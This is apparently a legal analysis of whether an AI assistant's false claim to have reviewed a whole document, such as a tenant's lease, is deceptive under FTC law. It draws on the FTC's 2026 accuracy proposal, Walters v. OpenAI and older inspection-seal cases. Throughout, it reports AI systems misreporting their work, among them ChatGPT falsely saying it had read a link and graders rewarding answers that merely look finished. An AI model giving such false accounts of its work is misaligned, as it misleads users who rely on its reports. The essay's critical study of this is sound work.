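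### Answers that differ for every user

Assistants word each answer anew, so a copy test of Answer B would cover only what one tenant saw. Testing every answer is impossible, and if the FTC's lawyers chose a single answer to test, the company could argue that they had picked the worst one.

Researchers could instead draw a random sample from the company's records of answers about uploaded documents where the action log showed that the assistant had read only part of the file. They would sort these answers by form, such as answers with citations and answers that don't mention how much the assistant read, and test perhaps 20 of each. This would give a range of net takeaways for each form. The survey would need more participants than usual because it would have to allow for differences between answers as well as between people.

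The Ab Force case offers some support for testing a sample. The FTC's expert tested only the most widely shown television commercial, and the FTC relied on its own reading of the others, which shared many of the same elements. Sayyed would require evidence for each company and each representation, so a survey of one company's answers could not simply be applied to a rival's. Apps also differ in what they display. The line "Reading your document" might strengthen the impression that the assistant read all of it, and a list of the pages opened might remove that impression, so survey participants should see the whole screen, not just the answer's text.

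A company could run a better test on its own users. After a random sample of answers about documents, it could ask users, "How much of your document do you think the assistant read?" and compare their replies with the action log. This would directly measure what users believe during real use, at little cost. The company may have reason not to ask, because if it learned that a quarter of its users were mistaken, it could no longer say it didn't know.

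## Whether a false report of checking is only a hallucination

If an AI assistant falsely told a tenant that it had reviewed her full lease, the company behind it would probably call the statement a hallucination, and its lawyers might argue that language models are known to make things up. The FTC gave that defence some support in July 2026, when a footnote in a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy put hallucinations largely outside section 5. Whether the footnote covers a false claim to have reviewed a document depends on why the FTC treats hallucinations this way.

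### The proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The proposal grew out of a dispute about state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the FTC to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which the administration believed would push companies to build ideological bias into their models. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the FTC missed its 90-day deadline by almost four months. By the time it published the proposal on 1 July, Colorado had repealed and replaced the law.

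The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July (91 Fed. Reg. 41638). Two commissioners voted for it and none against, and the public had until 31 July to comment. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal, and the FTC does not seem to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC interprets section 5, without binding the courts or creating new duties for companies.

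The FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, expressly and by implication, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". Consumers therefore don't expect a system to serve some other, undisclosed purpose. A company that steers its system towards such a purpose without adequate disclosure probably deceives them. Most of the examples are political. In one, a developer trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". A company could avoid liability with a prominent disclosure, but not with a line in its terms of service.

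Supporters of the proposal can point to a real problem: customers cannot see what a developer trained a model to do. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC worries that people will pay for a service that does not behave as advertised, or rely on worse answers because of a developer's "hidden agenda". Sayyed criticizes much of the proposal but agrees that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had materially different aims. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue in its comment *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), though it considers the proposal incomplete.

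The same argument applies to false reports of checking. The tenant can't see the action log or the training, and she relies on the company for both.

### Footnote 46

The exception for hallucinations is in footnote 46. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), hallucinations come from technological and resource limitations rather than design decisions, so they do not by themselves raise a section 5 problem. Consumer Finance Monitor adds that misrepresenting how likely hallucinations are could still be deceptive.

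That qualification is consistent with the rest of the law. A statement about how often a product makes mistakes is an ordinary claim about the product, and the FTC had already taken action against Workado over the claimed accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned financial firms that a chatbot's wrong answer may itself violate other rules that require the information to be accurate.

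The reason for footnote 46 is probably that a hallucination need not break the promise that the FTC attributes to AI companies, which is to provide the best output possible within technical limits. The FTC accepts that their systems "purport to only strive for, rather than guarantee, complete accuracy", and a company may still have been striving for accuracy when its model invents a clause in a lease. The footnote can't be based on an exception for innocent mistakes, because a company's motives are irrelevant under the same proposal.

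The statement "I reviewed the full lease" has no such qualification. It describes finished work, and it is false if the assistant opened only 12 pages, however hard the company tries to be accurate in general. The FTC could bring a case over that statement without relying on the industry-wide promise, so an exception to that promise does not help the company much.

### What the critics would change

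Sayyed's main objection is that the FTC assumed this industry-wide promise instead of proving it for each company. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, point out in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the FTC's footnotes quote quite different promises. xAI sells its Grok assistant as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic says it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure".

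The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours light regulation, adds that the major providers expressly warn users about errors. It doubts that the marketing quoted in the proposal could support a case, and it wants the FTC to identify a concrete, material claim before bringing one. An assistant's statement that "I reviewed the full lease" is a very concrete claim.

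The three digital rights groups object more fundamentally and want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that "Section 5 reaches representations about products, not the content of expressive products." They support the FTC's cases against companies that overstated what their AI could do, for example by claiming it could replace a lawyer, but say a system can be inaccurate even if no one marketed it deceptively. The Cato Institute similarly warns in its *Public Comment re Federal Trade Commission Request* that the FTC could punish a company that "merely makes a mistake". Footnote 46 partly addresses that concern, and Sayyed wants to keep and expand it.

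Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, thinks the proposal already distinguishes a product's marketing from its output, because it covers statements about AI models but not statements by them. On his reading, a company could give its chatbot any political slant, provided it had not promised otherwise, expressly or by implication.

A verification claim is on both sides of this line, because it is an output that describes the product itself. Policing "there is no fee" would require the FTC to decide what leases say, but it could test "I reviewed the full lease" by using the log to count the pages the assistant opened. The groups might reply that the claim is still part of the output and that the government should not police outputs at all. But they mainly fear an official arbiter of truth on matters such as elections and vaccines, and whether the assistant opened page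 31 is not a political question. They also accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries.

Several critics also think the FTC had too little evidence. Sayyed notes that the agency's main support for the idea that companies secretly train models to distort facts was one news story about an employee's remarks. The evidence of false reports of checking is much better, because researchers have measured them and developers have described them in their system cards.

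The remaining criticisms matter less here. Sayyed would delete the section on state law, because a company can obey a state's rules and disclose that it does so. He would also apply the disclosure principle to every hidden objective, whatever its politics.

### The case for calling it an error

The best argument for treating a false "I checked" like any other mistake is that the model generates "I reviewed the full lease" just as it generates "there is no fee", and nobody at the company chose either sentence. It seems arbitrary to excuse one and penalize the other. The company also has no hidden agenda of the kind the FTC had in mind, and would presumably prefer its assistant to tell the truth.

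A practical worry is that companies may train their assistants to stop describing their work if reports of checking carry legal risk and bare conclusions don't. ICLE warns that an overbroad approach to deception could lead AI providers to give consumers less information. An assistant that said only "there is no fee" would leave the tenant with less to go on than one that tried, imperfectly, to say what it had read.

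This worry is a reason for the law to cover implied claims, so that a company can't escape liability by having its assistant say less. It is a weak reason to excuse express claims, because an assistant can still describe its work accurately, as in "I read pages 1 to 12", at no legal risk.

### The case against

How the sentence came about matters less than what the deployer needed to prevent it. To stop a model from misstating tenancy law, a deployer would have to know all of tenancy law and check every answer against it. To stop Answer A, which claims a review of the full lease, it needs only the list of pages that its own software sent to the model. Technical limits may explain why the model stopped at page 12, and even why it then wrote "full", but not why the deployer displayed the sentence when its log showed that the model had not received the full lease.

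The reference to resource limitations in footnote 46 raises a similar point. Suppose that a deployer limits its assistant to reading 12 pages of any document to save money. Companies are entitled to sell a cheap service with this resource limit, but the limit gives them no reason to tell a customer that the assistant read 40 pages. Telling her the true number would add almost nothing to their costs.

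A third argument is that a false report of checking is partly the result of a design decision if the developer's graders reward answers that merely look finished, as OpenAI's did with o3. Footnote 46 excuses only errors that do not result from design decisions. One could even argue that training a model to score well with a grader steers it away from what its users want.

The training argument is weaker than the one from the log, though. The FTC's examples involve deliberate aims that a company hides, but nobody set out to reward false reports. For most models, there is also little evidence about which part of training caused the problem. To build a case on training, the FTC would have to reconstruct how a developer made its model, when it could instead compare the assistant's statement with the log.

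Some false reports are close to ordinary hallucinations because the log can't show that they are false. An assistant might, for example, claim to have rechecked a sum without using any tool. The company can't readily catch such an error, and the reasoning behind footnote 46 fits these cases much better.

### Confining the law to what can be verified

Sayyed would draw the line roughly here, by confining the FTC's theory to objectively verifiable matters. His examples are whether a system "consulted identified sources", followed a stated constraint or avoided specified data. He would exclude the quality, viewpoint and persuasiveness of advice.

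If the tenant tells the assistant to read every page before answering, that is a stated constraint, and the log shows whether the assistant followed it. The claim "I reviewed the full lease" is verifiable, but adding "carefully" introduces a claim that mostly isn't. Advice that the tenant would be happier in a different flat falls outside the limit, so the FTC would not have to judge it.

The limit would not settle every case, because no log can show whether Answer B, which merely cited clause 14, implied a full reading.

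A bigger weakness is that the company controls the records. If "verifiable" means that the FTC can check a claim against a log, a deployer could exempt its assistant's claims from the law by deleting the logs every night. The substantiation rule offers a way around this because it requires the company to hold the evidence, so a missing log should count against the company. Sayyed endorses that rule in general but does not discuss deleted records.

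He also wants footnote 46 to state that "ordinary multi-objective optimization", or training that balances several aims at once, is lawful. An assistant has to balance thoroughness against speed and cost, and calling that deceptive would be unreasonable. But if the FTC adopted his wording, it should add that the exemption does not cover false accounts of how the assistant struck that balance. Otherwise a company could defend Answer A by saying that its assistant had been trained to be quick.

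### What knowing the rate changes

Deception does not require intent, so a developer that has never measured its assistant's false reports can face an injunction as easily as one that measures them every week, though knowledge matters in other ways.

The distinction matters most for what the company says about its product. Suppose a developer's tests show that its assistant leaves pages unread in 5% of document reviews and claims a full review in half of those. One review in 40 then contains a false report. If the developer advertises that the assistant "always tells you exactly what it read", its own tests disprove the claim. The advertisement would misrepresent the likelihood of errors, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor, footnote 46 leaves such misrepresentations open to challenge.

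A developer that says nothing about its assistant's rate of false reports is harder to hold liable. Moriarty discusses *International Harvester*, an FTC case about tractors that could spray hot fuel from their tanks. The FTC's staff argued that offering a product for sale implied a basic level of safety, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners rejected this theory of "pure omission", saying that they could not accept it "without expanding that concept virtually without limits". Selling an assistant without publishing its rate of false reports looks much like a pure omission. But when the assistant falsely tells the tenant "I reviewed the full lease", the omission theory isn't needed, because the company's product has made a false statement.

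A company that knows the rate will also find it harder to blame technical limits. At 100,000 reviews a month, the hypothetical figures imply about 2,500 false reports, and the company can use its logs to find them. If it expects thousands of false reports and could find them but doesn't look, it has made a decision about its product. That decision would matter if the FTC sought money as well as an injunction.

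Companies may respond by measuring less. Publishing a rate in a system card helps customers and researchers, and it would be perverse if the companies that did so faced the most legal trouble. The FTC could reduce this risk by asking what a competent company in the same position would have found out, so that companies would gain no advantage by avoiding looking.

### Whether unfairness fits better

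Section 5 also bans unfair practices, even when no statement is misleading. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In *International Harvester*, the commissioners rejected the deception theory but found the tractor maker's silence unfair.

The 2026 proposal takes no position on unfairness. Sayyed and ICLE both approve, partly because they doubt that a slanted answer is a substantial injury. Sayyed points out that the FTC's policy normally excludes emotional and other subjective harms. ICLE argues that an unfairness case about misleading chatbot answers would treat speech itself as the injury and so conflict with the First Amendment.

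A false report of checking can cause a more conventional injury. If the tenant moves out because of Answer A and then owes a fee, she has lost money. She could have avoided the loss by reading the lease herself, but the assistant had just given her a reason not to. ICLE thinks competition protects consumers because they can test rival products and switch. That protection is weak when they can't see the fault, and Sayyed accepts that having alternatives is not enough if a practice is undisclosed and difficult to detect.

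Quick and cheap answers are a benefit, but the false sentence adds nothing to it. The FTC could also define the unfair practice as displaying reports of checking without comparing them with the log. This definition would focus on how the company runs its service and might weaken ICLE's objection, though a court would still notice that the case was about what the assistant wrote.

The difficulty with an unfairness case is proving injury. The lease, not the assistant, imposed the fee, so the FTC would have to show that people lost money because they acted on false reports. If the lease contains no fee, the tenant loses nothing and the unfairness case is weak, though Answer A is still deceptive.

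Deception is therefore the better fit for express claims and for implied claims that a survey can establish. Unfairness would be more useful where an assistant says nothing about its work. If a company knew that its assistant routinely skipped pages of medical bills, and users lost money as a result, the FTC could challenge the practice without proving that any answer implied a full reading.

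## Whether the answer counts as the company's own statement

Nobody at the company wrote "I reviewed the full lease", so the company might try to disown the sentence. The FTC could treat it as the company's own representation, or as a fault in a product that the company had advertised as honest. Where one company supplies the model and another runs the service, the FTC could also accuse the supplier of giving others the means to deceive.

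### A chatbot on an airline's website

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction in time, but didn't get it.

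Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The customer, Moffatt, won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

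The decision carries limited weight because it came from a small-claims tribunal, an employee represented the airline, and the airline never explained why a chatbot should be treated separately. Moffatt also had to show that Air Canada had been careless, which the FTC does not have to show to get an injunction.

Still, the reasoning in *Moffatt* suits verification claims well. The chatbot misstated Air Canada's own refund policy, which the airline knew better than any customer could. A company is also best placed to know what work its assistant did, but not what a stranger's lease says. *Moffatt* is therefore better support for holding a company to its assistant's statement "I reviewed the full lease" than to "there is no fee".

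Rivers also assumed that fare evidence the airline failed to produce would not have helped its case. If a tribunal took the same approach to a missing action log, withholding the log would weaken the deployer's defence.

American law had reached a similar position by 1954, when a federal appeals court held in *Standard Distributors v. FTC* that a company was responsible for its sales agents' false statements even though it had tried to prevent them. An AI model is not legally an agent, but it would be odd if a company could avoid responsibility by replacing its sales staff with software.

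At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson criticized human-like descriptions of AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Ferguson said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, people don't ask "what do we do about the tool?" Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, also reports that Ferguson placed responsibility on the human operators.

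Ferguson was speaking after AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and his remarks don't bind a court. The comparison with a tool also leaves open who is responsible. The tenant was in a sense the one using the tool, since she told the assistant to review her lease, but she did not tell it to report work it hadn't done. If a shop sells a tape measure with the wrong markings, the customer is not to blame for the false measurement.

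### Passing on someone else's words

A company can sometimes publish a false statement without it counting as the company's own. *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), a High Court of Australia case, concerned paid links that Google had shown beside its search results. The links' headlines named a business other than the advertiser, which falsely suggested that the two were connected. The Australian regulator sued Google under a law against misleading or deceptive conduct in trade. As with section 5, a company could break that law even if it acted reasonably and honestly.

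By the time of the appeal, everyone accepted that the links were misleading but disputed whether Google had misled anyone by showing them. According to the main judgment, this depends on whether ordinary and reasonable users would think the company had adopted or endorsed the claim. If the company is plainly not the source and passes the information on "for what it is worth", it probably isn't misleading anyone itself.

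The regulator pointed out that Google's software could insert a user's search terms into a headline and that Google presented the links as responses to the user's search. The judges were not persuaded, because the advertisers had determined every relevant part of each link. They wrote that Google "does not create, in any authorial sense," the links it displays. Users could also see where the links came from, since each appeared under the heading "Sponsored Links" with the advertiser's web address.

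No advertiser writes an assistant's answer. The tenant wrote the question and the landlord supplied the lease, but neither wrote "I reviewed the full lease". The Australian Government Solicitor's summary of the case, *High Court finds Google not responsible for misleading ‘sponsored links’* (2013), suggests that an intermediary might be liable if it had written even part of an advertisement's text. The company's system writes all of an assistant's answer.

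The Australian ruling would help a company more if its assistant had repeated someone else's claim. If the assistant wrote, "The landlord's website says there are no exit fees," the company could argue that it was only passing on the landlord's claim. The implied claim that the assistant had looked at the website would still be the company's own.

Justice Hayne agreed that Google should win but refused to adopt a general rule that a publisher is liable only if it endorses an advertisement. He reasoned that the Australian law prohibited misleading conduct, and that conduct can mislead without being a representation. On his approach, a regulator could ask whether showing the tenant that sentence was likely to mislead her, without deciding whose statement it was.

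In June 2026, a court in Munich distinguished search results from text that Google's AI writes. It ruled that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, are the company's own words and that Google is liable for false claims in them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* that the decision could affect every AI answer service if it stands. Google plans to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

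In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling allows the case to continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

### The false "yes" in *Walters v. OpenAI*

OpenAI won the leading American case on a chatbot's false statements, partly because it had warned users about errors. The case was about defamation, but the conversation behind it included two false claims of verification.

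OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes Frederick Riehl's conversation with ChatGPT. On 3 May 2023, Riehl, who edited a website about gun rights, wanted a summary of a new lawsuit against the attorney general of Washington State. He first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them accurately. He then started a new chat and gave it only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied, correctly, that it had no internet access and could not retrieve documents.

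Riehl sent the link again. This time ChatGPT stated it had reviewed "the document", and it described a lawsuit about embezzlement. He asked "can you read this" and repeated the link. It answered "yes" and identified the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host Riehl had known for years. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters or embezzlement.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI first tried to have the case dismissed, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is a tool and not a publisher. Judge Tracie Cason refused in a one-page order with little explanation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* (2024). In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on three grounds:

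- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or under the stricter test for public figures.
- Walters had no damages to recover, and he had admitted that he suffered no actual harm.

None of these grounds depends on attributing the words to someone other than OpenAI. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman quotes the judge as asking, on negligence, what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done. This wording gives little support to the idea that a chatbot's words belong to nobody, though it is not a ruling that OpenAI was the publisher.

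The part of the ruling most relevant to consumer law concerns how a reasonable reader would understand ChatGPT's answer. Riehl had seen a notice under the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and he knew from experience that it made things up. The judge also relied on ChatGPT's own statement that it could not open the link, according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The institute welcomes the ruling for encouraging companies to warn users.

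Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader, though. He had the complaint, sat on the board of the organization that had filed it, and realized almost immediately that the summary was wrong. The tenant has her lease but doesn't know what is on page 31. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects warnings to carry less weight as people come to trust AI more. Goldman, by contrast, writes that there is little future in defamation claims if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat them now.

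Riehl testified that he at one point suspected ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters by reading files that were not public. OpenAI replied that no reasonable user could have thought so, since this version had no internet access. But Riehl was an experienced user and had just been told about that limit. If he could still suspect that the system had searched private files, less experienced users could easily believe it had opened a public link.

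The judge's reasoning on fault doesn't apply under section 5. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The judge rejected this because it would amount to strict liability, but liability is strict when the FTC seeks an injunction for deception.

OpenAI's expert also testified that a developer can't feasibly check the factual accuracy of answers as the model writes them. That is a fair defence of the sentence about embezzlement, but a poor one of the "yes" to "can you read this", because OpenAI knew that this version could not open links.

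### Published behaviour rules as promises

A regulator could avoid treating each answer as the company's statement by looking instead at what the company had said about its assistant. The answer would then be evidence that the company's description was false. The FTC's cases against exaggerated claims about AI products follow this pattern, and even strong critics of the agency accept them.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that models should not mislead users by making false statements or by deliberately omitting information that would materially change what users understand. Answer A breaks both rules if the model had information showing that it had not read the whole lease.

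These documents set out how a developer wants its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that its models did not yet fully follow it. A model that breaks one of these rules does not by itself break a promise to a customer. A consumer who read the documents carefully would learn that the developer was training its model to be honest about its work, but not that the model always would be. One false report would not disprove the claim about training. Evidence that the developer had knowingly rewarded false reports would disprove it, and internal tests showing that the training had barely worked might also do so if the company continued to present its model as honest.

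Few tenants will have read either document, but the FTC has long brought deception cases over broken privacy policies, which customers also seldom read. However, a privacy policy usually describes what the company itself does with people's data, and the company can choose to keep to it, whereas a developer can't make a model honest just by deciding that it should be.

Zweifel-Keegan believes that the FTC can enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September 2026. These included building new layers of accountability into the development process, and it is easier to establish whether a company did that than to decide how honest its model is in general.

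Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) reports that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman at the time, Timothy Muris, said that doing so would have meant evaluating the news itself, a task that the First Amendment leaves to the public. The same problem arises with a broad promise that an assistant will be "truthful", but not with a promise that it will accurately report which pages it read, because the FTC could check those reports against the logs.

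Behaviour rules are weak evidence of a promise on their own, but stronger evidence when a company repeats them in its marketing. If a developer advertised that its assistant "never claims to have read something it hasn't", the FTC could treat that as an ordinary product claim. The FTC would find it much harder to make this argument against a company that promised nothing about honesty. The same is true of a property website that runs its lease helper on Claude, because the website never adopted Anthropic's rules and its customers may not know they exist.

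### Supplying the means to deceive

The FTC can also act against a company that supplies others with the means to deceive. The Supreme Court endorsed this idea in *Federal Trade Commission v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a case about a manufacturer that labelled underwear as wool when much of it was partly cotton. The shops knew what the labels meant, but their customers did not. The Court held the manufacturer responsible even though it had not sold to those customers itself.

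In 2024 the FTC applied this idea to AI in a case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The FTC alleged that subscribers could use it to post fake reviews. Rytr agreed to a consent order, a settlement that the FTC can enforce. Ferguson, then a commissioner, and Melissa Holyoak dissented. In Zweifel-Keegan's summary, they objected that the FTC was punishing a developer because other people might misuse a tool with many uses, and had not proved substantial injury that consumers could not avoid.

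By the end of 2025, Ferguson was chairman and the FTC had cancelled the order. The agency concluded that the original case had not met the legal requirements of section 5 and had placed an undue burden on AI innovation. A developer could now cite that decision against any claim that it is liable for how others use its model.

A Rytr review did no harm until a subscriber posted it as a real customer's opinion, but "I reviewed the full lease" is already false when it appears on the tenant's screen, without anyone misusing it. In that respect, a false report of checking is closer to the label on the underwear. The manufacturer, though, deliberately put the same false description on its goods, while a model writes a false report only some of the time. The comparison would be stronger if a developer sold a document-review model knowing that it often misreported how much it had read.

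### Developers, deployers and business customers

If the tenant uses Anthropic's own Claude app, Anthropic is the only company to hold responsible. If she uses a property website's lease helper that runs on Claude, the website's operator is the more natural defendant, because it displayed the answer under its own name.

The website could argue that it was only passing on the words of Anthropic's model. In an earlier Australian case, which the High Court discussed in the Google appeal, an estate agent put a seller's inaccurate survey diagram in a brochure. The agent was not liable because he had passed the diagram on without endorsing it. To rely on that reasoning, the website would have to make clear that the answer came from another company and that it took no position on whether the answer was true. A line such as "Powered by Claude" is not enough. The website was also selling the review,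 so it could hardly say it had no interest in whether the review had taken place.

Anthropic would be harder to hold liable in this example. It made no statement to the tenant under its own name, and after the Rytr reversal the FTC might be reluctant to treat a general-purpose model as a means of deception. The website's software may also have caused the false report by giving the model only part of the lease without marking the omission, in which case even an honest model could have written Answer A.

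Business customers can pass on a false report without knowing it. Suppose a letting agent asks an assistant to review the lease, receives Answer A and tells the tenant, "We've checked your lease and there's no fee." The agent has made a false verification claim of its own, but it is also a victim, since the assistant misled it just as it would have misled the tenant. The FTC has brought cases to protect small businesses from deception, so it could treat the agent as a consumer of the AI service. The European Directive would protect the tenant in her dealings with the agent, but it wouldn't cover the agent's dealings with the AI company.

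### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, which is why a social network is usually not liable for its users' posts. The law defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

Section 230's protection is a poor fit for a developer that runs its own assistant, because the developer's model composed the answer. The Supreme Court has not decided the question, but during arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and might not be protected. OpenAI relied on defamation law and the First Amendment in its brief in *Walters* and did not mention section 230.

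A deployer has a slightly better argument, since it can say that the developer's model provided the text. But the deployer usually writes the model's instructions, chooses what the model receives and asks it for the answer, so a court could easily find the deployer responsible for the answer "in part". The protection is more plausible for material that the assistant repeats, such as a paragraph from the landlord's website, than for the assistant's statement that it has read that website.

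### The First Amendment

The stronger defence is that an assistant's output is protected speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation base this argument on several Supreme Court cases. The Court held that video games are protected speech even though what appears on screen depends on the player. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange the posts they show. The groups argue that developers make comparable choices when they train a model. They add that users have a separate right to receive the model's output, and that speech stays protected when it is sold as a product.

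Courts have not settled whether this reasoning extends to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot he had been using. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the claims continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's ruling.

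A company that says an answer is protected because it reflects the company's own editorial choices can't easily say in the same case that the answer is not its statement. It could avoid some of this tension by relying instead on users' right to receive information, but the tenant has little interest in receiving a false report that someone has read her lease.

Even if the output is speech, the government can prohibit false or misleading commercial speech, though the company could reply that an answer about a lease isn't commercial. The three groups also object that any federal standard of accuracy depends on the content of speech, because officials can't apply it without examining a system's output. A rule against false verification claims would depend on content too, since the FTC would have to read "I reviewed the full lease" to decide whether it was false.

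The FTC's July 2026 proposal has been compared to an order telling newspapers how to report the truth, and the comparison also raises a problem for regulating verification claims. If a newspaper falsely stated that its reporter had read every page of a public report, few people would want the FTC to prosecute it. But a newspaper publishes to the world on subjects it chooses, while an assistant that reviews a lease is doing a job for one customer. The assistant is more like an accountant who tells a client that he has examined the accounts, and hardly anyone thinks the First Amendment lets an accountant charge for an examination he did not carry out.

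That reply is stronger the more closely the false statement is tied to the service. It works best when a user has paid for a review and the assistant falsely reports completing it, and less well when a free chatbot says during an argument about politics that it has read a certain book. The government would have much weaker commercial grounds for policing the claim about the book, even if a log proved it false.

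## Enforcement against false claims of inspection and of AI accuracy

The FTC has brought several cases against companies that claimed to have checked something and hadn't, or that had checked less than customers would think. These cases concerned website seals, environmental certificates and used cars, and the FTC announced the main ones between 2010 and 2016. Its AI cases came later and are mostly about advertising that made claims of accuracy or skill the company could not support. An assistant's "I reviewed the full lease" more closely resembles the older cases, though none of them involved AI.

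### Seals, certificates and used cars

| Company | Claim to the public | What the FTC alleged | Legal theory | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlScan (2010) | It had verified the websites that displayed its seals, as of today's date | It did little or no checking of many sites, and no daily review | False claim to have taken reasonable steps to verify | Ban on such claims, removal of the seals, $102,000 from the founder, $750,000 judgment suspended |
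| Tested Green (2011) | Certified businesses had passed an environmental evaluation | All 129 paying applicants got a certificate without one | Supplying the means to deceive, plus false endorsements | Ban on misrepresentations, duty to disclose ties to endorsers |
| TRUSTe (2014) | It rechecked every company with its privacy seal each year | It skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews | False claim to have recertified every company | Ban on such claims, $200,000, extra reporting on its children's privacy programme |
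| General Motors, Jim Koons, Lithia (2016) | Their used cars had passed a rigorous inspection | Some cars had safety recalls that nobody had repaired | Failure to disclose a fact that the inspection claim made important | 20-year orders, disclosure beside inspection claims, letters to recent buyers |

ControlScan sold seals that online shops displayed to reassure their customers. Each seal had an icon, such as a padlock or a tick, and a stamp with the current date, usually beside the word "verified". A shopper who clicked on a seal saw a pop-up about ControlScan's checks. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010) sets out what each seal required. For the "Privacy Protected" seal, a shop had to post a privacy policy, but ControlScan did not check whether the shop followed it. The "Privacy Reviewed" seal went to shops that had posted no privacy policy.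 The "Registered Member" seal went to shops where ControlScan's scan had found an actual or potential severe vulnerability, and they could keep it indefinitely.

A fourth seal, "Verified Secure", is the most useful comparison for an assistant that does part of a job. ControlScan did scan those sites once a week, but the date stamp suggested a check every day. The FTC left this seal out of its charge that the company had failed to verify security, but the weekly scans did not prevent a separate charge that the date stamp overstated how often the company checked.

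ControlScan's founder paid $102,000 under his own settlement. The company could not afford its $750,000 judgment, so it would have to pay only if it had misrepresented its finances.

Tested Green did even less. Its website said that applicants would answer questions about their environmental practices, and that those seeking the more expensive "Pro" certificate would also supply documents and might receive a visit. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Nonprofit Management LLC* (2011), applicants only had to give a name and address and pay $189.95 or $549.95 by card. The company advertised 45,000 certifications, and later 65,000, but the FTC counted 129.

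The businesses that bought these certificates must have known that nobody had asked them any questions. Their customers were at risk, because they saw the logo and a "certification verification page" and had no way to know how little checking Tested Green had done. The FTC therefore charged Tested Green with supplying the means to deceive, the theory it later used, and then abandoned, against Rytr. The theory was stronger against Tested Green, because every certificate was false when the company issued it.

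The TRUSTe case is different because the company did a great deal of checking. It scanned clients' websites, interviewed clients, collected documents and tested sites by hand. It also published rules under which every company with a seal "shall undergo recertification" each year. The FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) alleges that TRUSTe did not carry out the annual review in over 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013.

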